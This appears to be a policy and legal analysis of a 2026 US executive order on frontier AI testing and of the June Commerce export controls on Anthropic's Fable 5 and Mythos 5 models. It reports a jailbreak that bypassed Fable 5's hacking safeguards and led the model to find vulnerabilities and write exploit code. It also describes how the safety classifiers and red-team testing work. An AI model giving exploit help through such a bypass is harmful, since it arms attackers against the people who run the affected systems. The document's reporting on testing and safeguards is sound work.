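In the second step, it is not entirely clear who decides whether a particular model qualifies. Read strictly, the order has the NSA director set the threshold but provides only that developers may engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether their models qualify. Both decisions rely on the same tests, so the director is the most likely person to make both. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for resolving a disagreement over a partner or a date. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that disagrees can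 go ahead with its launch.

Section 2 gives agencies separate cyber defence tasks, most due by 2 July. CISA was to issue directives on protecting civilian networks, and Treasury was to form the clearinghouse for software flaws. A technology industry source told Axios that Treasury's expertise for that job was unclear, and CSIS noted that the departments with most of the government's cyber specialists had only consulting roles in it. The most likely reasons for choosing Treasury are Bessent's early interest and the banks' exposure.

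Under section 3(c), no one may treat section 3 as authority for a compulsory system of licences, permits or advance approval, whether for developing new models or for making them available to others. Agencies therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to make a developer wait, but they keep their statutory powers, including the export powers that Commerce invoked ten days later. A developer cannot enforce the clause in court, and a President can amend or revoke it. The May draft contained the same sentence, but it had not reassured Sacks because he worried about what a later government might do.

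According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, since that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### A sample launch calendar

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait much longer. Several summaries, including those of King & Spalding and WIRED, instead describe it as a period before public launch. Levi and colleagues advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days in their launch schedules, but a company that followed every step would need more time.

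The dates below are for a hypothetical model that is ready on 18 August. They assume two weeks of tests and 30 days with trusted partners, but the order does not set either length.

| Step | Signed order (30 days) | May draft (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer submits the model for tests | 18 August | 18 August |
| Tests show a covered model; government access begins | 1 September | 1 September |
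| Trusted partners receive the model | 1 October | 30 November |
| Public launch | 31 October | 30 December |
| Total wait | 74 days | 134 days |

The review's share of the wait depends on what the developer would have done without it. A company that had planned to launch to everyone on 18 August would be delayed by 74 days, and one that had planned to spend a month with partners first would be delayed by 44. The partner stage could also run longer. Mythos Preview had been with Anthropic's partners for eight weeks when Trump signed the order, and a stage of that length would move the public launch in the table to 26 November. The delay could be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and the government could run its tests while the developer finished its own.

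### What did not exist on 9 June

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, the order was a week old and the deadline for the review process was 53 days away. The agencies had no framework for developers to join and completed one only after that deadline. The NSA had not announced a threshold, so companies could not know whether their models were covered, and there was no agreed way to choose trusted partners. In early June, CISA was still planning its directive on federal networks, according to Defense One. Developers could still have their models tested before launch under their voluntary agreements with CAISI.

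## 9 to 30 June 2026: Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against its use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the limited-access programme that Anthropic had started in April. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either version, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Commerce lifted the last of the restrictions on 30 June.

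### The safeguards at launch

In April Anthropic had considered models of this class too dangerous for the public. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the company was confident that new guardrails would keep people from misusing Fable 5's hacking skills. The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a user's exchange with the model and block it if it looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material.

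Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed despite its safeguards. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

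### 11 June: Amazon's warning

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported the finding to Anthropic first.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. According to two people familiar with Amazon, the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

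Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other unnamed companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies had themselves found a workaround in Fable 5. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

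It is also unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026).

### 12 June: the calls and the letter

After Jassy's warning, Bessent held an emergency meeting with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to Politico, as cited by the Korean news outlet Digital Today. The administration then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

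An official told Axios that these efforts took up hours of Friday morning. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. In a series of calls with Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Nolan, citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

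The two sides disagree about how quickly Amodei came to the phone. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic says it took Amodei himself an hour and a quarter. Both figures could be right if other executives answered first.

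Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline had passed. According to the company source's timings, that deadline applied to the earlier request, though some accounts treat it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick all worked to have the model withdrawn, and Lutnick signed the letter. It is less certain who made the decision. On the day, an administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department had decided to act. Three weeks later, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quoted a US official as saying that Lutnick had called Amodei at President Trump's direction to warn him that the letter was coming. Both accounts could be true, because the President can direct the department that holds the legal power, but both come from unnamed officials.

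Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Treasury and the cyber director's office, which had helped press Anthropic, therefore had no formal part in the order. The signature was also unusual, because a deputy assistant secretary normally signs BIS letters of this kind.

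### What the letter required

The public first saw the text on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it. It was an "is informed" letter, like those that Commerce had sent to chip companies. Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's report, gives the central requirement. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before it supplied either model to any other country, or to a foreign person in any location. The requirement covered:

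- exports from the United States to any country, including close allies;
- reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another;
- in-country transfers, which in export law usually means a change of user or use within a foreign country;
- deemed exports, and their equivalent abroad, deemed reexports.

The order required Anthropic to hold a licence before a bank in Paris could use Fable 5, or before a French engineer without permanent residency could use it at Anthropic's own offices in San Francisco. It did not require a licence for an American citizen in Ohio or for lawful permanent residents, although many news reports described it as limiting the models to US citizens.

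Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license", which BIS grants to a particular applicant for particular transactions. Lutnick explained how to apply and warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply. The letter gave no end date.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies them as a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the military-intelligence rule in the export regulations. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether either power covers a model that customers use over the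 internet.

Reports differ on whether the letter gave reasons. Reuters reported that Lutnick had noted a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports could both be accurate if Lutnick named the risk without giving evidence of it. Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak was behind the order.

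### Why Anthropic switched both models off for everyone

The letter imposed a licence requirement under which Anthropic could still lawfully serve Americans in the United States. But the requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An account with an American billing address may belong to someone on a student visa, and an American company may give its foreign staff access through a single contract. Any mistake could have exposed Anthropic to criminal penalties.

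Mythos 5 had few customers, and Anthropic knew who they were, but they could have foreign employees. Anthropic also had many foreign-born workers who needed the models. The company left its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, available to everyone.

A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal. If that account is right, Commerce used a rule about foreign access to achieve a recall that no statute lets it order directly.

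### The two accounts

David Sacks, the President's former AI and crypto adviser, gave the fullest public account of the administration's side in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Most of the rest of the administration's account comes from anonymous officials. Anthropic published its account under its own name, though its sources privately added details.

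| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak exposed | The full cyber abilities of the stronger model (officials, in Fox Business) | Known, minor vulnerabilities that rival models can also find |
| Whether the company refused to act | Amodei called the risk minor and would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model (Sacks) | It received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything (source, in Fox Business) |
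| Why only Anthropic | Other models do not reach the level that Mythos set (official, in Axios) | The same standard would stop almost every new launch by any developer |

Most of the public technical evidence supports Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried could also write the one piece of exploit code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

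Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, described only the discovery of small, known flaws. On 30 June, the company acknowledged that the model had also produced code to exploit one of them.

The comparison with other models does not fully answer the administration's concern either. Officials feared what people might do with a model of Mythos-level skill if they bypassed its safeguards, and Amazon's report shows only what its researchers had obtained so far. Even if a technique gets only routine work out of weaker models, it might produce something more harmful with a stronger one. Anthropic replied that this technique produced only routine defensive work, and the government has published no test showing otherwise.

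Both models were still running when the letter arrived, so Anthropic had not withdrawn them when asked. Accounts differ on whether it also refused to repair the flaw, but a repair was never possible in 90 minutes. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing a problem of this type would take weeks (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, republished in The Irish Times).

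Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by posting that events kept proving his department had been right to throw the company out. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

### The suspicion of Chinese access

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 13 June that officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti relied on one unnamed source and could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

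Two days later the White House gave its own version in Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), saying it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Mythos 5 did not launch until 9 June, so the entity must have had access to the earlier Mythos Preview.

Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and that the administration had approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for considering it linked with China. A source close to Anthropic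 said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to.

According to the Post, the episode damaged trust in Anthropic among national security officials, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. That would help explain why the administration issued an order about a day after a phone call. It would also fit the letter's military-intelligence ground better than a jailbreak found by an American company does. But no official has published evidence that a Chinese organisation misused either model.

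### Whether the government had cleared Fable 5

People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before its launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the model's deployment. Another source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

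All these sources are unnamed, and at least two are close to Anthropic. In its published statements, the company confirms that the government helped test the safeguards but does not mention an approval. CAISI is the body most likely to have run the tests. Since it cannot formally clear a launch, "approved" may mean only that its testers raised no objection. Even so, one part of the department probably already knew the model well when another part restricted it.

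Fox Business, citing multiple sources, reports that the government had told Anthropic this launch would be the first test case for the 2 June executive order. The review process was not yet in place, so Anthropic had no formal decision to cite afterwards.

### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, and Cairncross joined them. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse.

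Part of the difficulty was that officials had described different conditions for lifting the controls. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could resolve the dispute. Another had told Axios that the model must stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. According to press reports, officials also insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could patch the jailbreak, but hardening government systems was up to the government, and many AI security experts think no developer can currently build guardrails that nobody can bypass.

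Besides Commerce and Cairncross, the talks involved the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Treasury chief information officer Sam Corcos and the NSA, according to Axios. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists and spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross. One source told Axios that Amodei had never stepped aside.

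Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found the company's first changes inadequate and required more. Anthropic wrote afterwards that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI considered the safeguards strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. CAISI's own assessment is not among the published documents.

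### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick's second letter, addressed to Brown, partly restored access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

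Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

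The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This was probably because Commerce could examine a list of about a hundred known institutions, whereas anyone could open an account and use Fable 5.

### The letter of 30 June

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide either one to anybody. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter for the New York Times, report that Anthropic had agreed to do three things in return:

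- look actively for security risks in the models and address them;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the licence requirement and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Changed circumstances could include another jailbreak, and Anthropic expects people to find more.

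On the same day, the company published more detailed promises to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, and provide computing power for government research. The two sides had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks in June, and the company also began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these.

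### Customers and allies

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Customers received no warning and had no part in the talks. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts did not provide for an interruption of this length, since they typically give credits for short outages and may allow termination after long ones. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government to have the order set aside.

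The restrictions came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed for a stock market listing weeks earlier. Investors also saw a risk to the wider industry. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that lasting restrictions would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Investors have valued Anthropic and OpenAI on the assumption that they can sell their best models around the world.

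Foreign governments had just as little notice. The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the order meant for its citizens. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it was shut off. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

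Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. The models were supposed to help allies find and fix flaws in their own systems, but the order cut those allies off along with everyone else.

Ending the licence requirement did not restore all of that access. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Three days later Axios reported that it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models.

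## Whether export control law supported the June order

The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, apparently before any court had considered whether they were lawful. The letter of 12 June could bind Anthropic as the company understood it only if Commerce had the power to require licences for these models and online access to a model counted as an export. Lawyers doubted both. The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the models' weights, and weakest for foreigners in the United States who only type questions into an app.

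According to Mayer Brown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two powers: section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the military-intelligence rule, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on emerging technologies.

### The military-intelligence rule

Paragraph (b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows a letter to cover "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)". BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" involving a military-intelligence use or user connected with one of ten countries: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela.

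The June order also covered Germany, Japan and every other ally. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it odd that Commerce used a rule about a defined set of countries to restrict all foreign nationals.

Commerce can point out that the danger must lie in one of the ten countries, but the paragraph does not limit where the exporter sends the item. BIS may require a licence for a sale to Dubai, for example, because the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, could buy a machine through a trading company there. Reaching an online service through a third country is even easier, since an officer needs only an account in someone else's name. The rule could therefore support a worldwide licence requirement if BIS found a worldwide risk of diversion.

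The word "specific" is a bigger obstacle. Commerce's letters to toolmakers in April 2026 concerned equipment for two named Chinese plants. In June Lutnick named two products but no customer, country or use. Commerce could argue that naming the products was specific enough, but any such letter has to name a product, so the word would then exclude almost nothing.

The rule's definitions narrow it further. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, operating, repairing or doing similar work on items from the US munitions list or certain related entries, in support of a military intelligence organisation. Searching a bank's software for flaws does not obviously qualify, even if a GRU officer does it. Lutnick also cited the risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end user", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. That ground depends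 less on what the user does with the model, but it covers only the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of armed forces and national guards, such as the GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Civilian intelligence agencies come under a separate section, 744.21, which is not among the grounds Mayer Brown lists.

Officials' suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos fit the rule only if the government could connect the users to military intelligence.

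BIS does not have to publish its evidence, and the rule does not define an unacceptable risk. The Harvard essay notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that BIS has not said which of two tests it applies. Anthropic's evidence about rival models matters a lot if BIS asks whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can get elsewhere, but hardly at all if a dangerous capability is reason enough for control, whoever else offers it. Hoefer sees a serious argument for each test. Controls on widely available capabilities lose American firms business and deny adversaries little, but nobody can recall a capability that has already spread.

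The licensing procedure is poorly suited to ordinary customers. An applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. For a customer such as a hospital in Manchester, Anthropic would have had no such information to include, but it would still have had to overcome BIS's presumption of denial.

Lutnick's own signature is unusual but probably not a defect under this rule. Paragraph (b) gives the power to BIS, which answers to him, and does not require a particular official to use it.

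### Emerging technology without the identification process

Section 4817(b)(1), which FindLaw reproduces, requires the Secretary of Commerce to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly authorized "is informed" letters for emerging technology, and the section does not limit controls to hostile countries. BIS used a public rule to impose worldwide controls on other emerging technologies, including quantum computing items and advanced chip-making equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security*.

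Subsection (a) causes the difficulty. It requires the President to lead a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must take into account:

- how far other countries have developed the technology;
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States;
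- how well export controls would limit its spread abroad.

The process must also include a public notice and comment period. Soon after ECRA became law, the law firm Akin Gump read the statute as effectively requiring BIS to lead such a process before adding controls (*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018).

Lutnick sent his letter without interagency review, three days after Fable 5 launched. The agencies cannot have taken public comment on the model in those three days. To rely on section 4817, Commerce would need to show that an earlier process had identified frontier models, or AI more broadly, as an emerging technology. It would then have to persuade a court that such a broad category covered two named products.

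The statute applies interim controls to technology already identified under subsection (a), so the identification has to come before an "is informed" letter. Commerce's best argument against this reading rests on the word "interim". Congress presumably wanted interim controls to be quick, and a control that had to wait for months of consultation would be useless in an emergency. But interim controls still have a purpose on this reading, because BIS can restrict an identified technology at once by letter while it writes a detailed regulation.

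Two other parts of the section are hard to reconcile with the order. When the Secretary sets the level of control, he must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology, but Lutnick set the same requirement for Britain and Russia. The Secretary also may not use this section to control anything described in section 1702(b), the part of sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as publications and films.

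According to the Harvard essay, the EAR lack that protection. That is true of the regulations in general, but Congress included the protection in section 4817 for controls imposed under that section. By citing section 4817, Lutnick gave opponents an argument they would not have had if he had relied only on the military-intelligence rule. Before ruling on that argument, a court would have to decide whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

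If section 4817 does not apply, the whole order, including its application to allies and to people living in the United States, depends on the military-intelligence rule.

### What Anthropic would have exported

Both powers cover only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can use a letter to require a licence for an export, but it cannot use one to make something an export that isn't already. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the June letter had this problem. Gizmodo reported that he called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model.) In his view, Anthropic could have kept serving customers abroad without breaking the terms of the letter, though it would have risked prosecution if a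 court disagreed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of an export includes "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner, and deemed exports. A deemed export requires a release, which occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. How these rules apply to an AI model depends on whether the item at issue is the model's weights, its answers or the ability to use it.

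In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Sending a file of weights to a customer's server in Frankfurt is plainly a transmission out of the United States. But BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in certain restricted countries.

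It is harder to decide whether export control law covers a foreign employee who studies the weights in San Francisco. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, which weights resemble in that a person cannot read them like source code. But BIS treated weights as technology in the Diffusion Rule's entry 4E091, where the "E" marks technology. Harvard Law Review also says that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, however, so a control on the weights alone would not have stopped the public service.

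A model's answers reach the customer, so an answer sent to a customer in Berlin leaves the United States. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as "information necessary" for purposes such as developing or using other items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 told a customer abroad how to build a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic might have exported controlled technology.

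The government's best way around the problem of release is to focus on the model's answers, because nobody disputes that the customer sees them. But this argument covers only a small share of answers. The EAR does not apply to information outside its definition of technology or to most published information, so it would not restrict a cake recipe or a summary of a published security notice. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick restricted the two models and did not mention their outputs or say which controlled items the models might help build.

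To justify banning all foreign use because some answers were dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. Rozenshtein calls this a preventive justification and notes that the two sides disagreed about the underlying facts. If the filters worked, the government could have restricted only particular kinds of output.

### Online access and the cloud

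Most people affected by the order only used the models online. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 customer sees the model's answers, but not its weights, design or source code.

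Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law, aimed at the "mere usage" of a model. Reddie (2026) thinks the law is less settled. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, he observes that officials increasingly see access to advanced AI as a strategically significant transfer of technology, even when the model stays on an American server. Lutnick's letter of 26 June fits that view. Its permission for partners and their foreign employees expressly covered deemed exports, and most of that permission would have been unnecessary if using the model were not an export.

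Commerce could cite the risk of distillation to support its position. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models this way. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, protecting the weights while selling unlimited answers leaves a large gap.

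BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with effort, work backwards from it to something like the source code. The Harvard essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a conversation with Fable 5 a release. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer ever asks, so the risk of it supports limits on bulk use better than a ban on a single French programmer.

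Commerce could also cite the EAR's treatment of software keys, the codes that allow a customer to use a program. BIS controls a key in the same way as the software it unlocks, and an API key allows a customer to use a model. But BIS ties the licence for a key to the licence for exporting the software, which suggests a customer who has received a copy, and an Anthropic customer receives only the key. A related rule on passwords and other "access information" applies where the sender knows that the transfer will lead to an unauthorised release of the technology or software, but an API key does not give anyone the weights.

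BIS defines "export" more broadly for certain encryption software, to include making it available for transfer to people abroad over the internet without adequate precautions. That rule still concerns software that the foreign user can download, and BIS has no similar definition for AI models. This suggests that BIS would need a new rule, and perhaps a new statute, to cover use without a download.

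### The exclusion for published software

Software is outside the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS's examples of this include subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the published information. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion, since anyone could subscribe to Fable 5.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because subscribers could use Fable 5 but could not obtain the software or pass it on. The exclusion fits an open-weight model, which anyone can download and copy, much better than a closed one. It fits Mythos 5 even less well than Fable 5, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

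Anthropic would also have had trouble combining this argument with its stronger one, that online access does not give customers the software. Selling access could count as publishing the software only if customers received the software, and that would bring Commerce closer to proving an export. A company can argue both positions in the alternative, but a judge is unlikely to accept both.

### The Remote Access Security Act

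Five months before the June order, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced the bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

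The sponsors were mainly concerned with chips. American rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent time on the same chips in a data centre outside China. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) quotes Lawler as saying that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items".

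The bill would add remote access to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item from somewhere other than the item's location, "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

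Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington State described the bill as covering people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But the text refers only to a "foreign person", which could include a German bank. It could also include a visa holder in California using a model on a server in Virginia, because the definition does not require the user to be abroad.

If the bill were law, Commerce would have a much stronger basis for an order like the one in June. It would still have to treat the model as an item under ECRA and make the finding of serious risk. Commerce would also have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

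Rozenshtein and others cite the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover remote use. That evidence is useful but not conclusive, because one chamber's view in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers. Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who managed the debate for his party, said more cautiously than Lawler that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. He also noted that the Biden administration had tried to restrict remote use of chips in the Diffusion Rule, which suggests that BIS then believed it had some power over remote use.

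The bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee in early August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. A Senate version, S. 3519, went to the same committee in December 2025.

### Four people and the June order

The table applies the letter to four hypothetical people, assuming that Commerce had the legal power to issue it and that only the meaning of "export" is in dispute.

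| Person | If online use counts as an export | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A bank employee in Berlin | Licence required | No licence under the letter |
| A visa holder using Fable 5 in California | Licence required | No licence under the letter |
| A permanent resident using Fable 5 in California | No licence | No licence |
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights | Licence required | Licence probably still required |

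When a bank in Berlin uses the model online, Anthropic sends answers from the United States to Germany but keeps the model. Before the letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence under the military-intelligence rule only if it knew of a forbidden use or user. If online use counts as an export, the letter requires a licence even without that knowledge, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. If online use does not count, the ordinary rules still apply to the content of an answer. Instructions for a controlled hacking tool, for example, might need a licence, depending on the tool's entry on the control list and the rules for Germany.

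Commerce's case is weakest when the user is a visa holder in the United States. If an Indian programmer on a work visa uses Fable 5 in San Jose, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce has to prove a deemed export. That requires a release of technology or source code, and using the model reveals neither the weights nor Anthropic's code. Anthropic might still have made a deemed export to India if Fable 5 wrote controlled source code for the programmer. The compiled version of the same program would not count, because it is object code.

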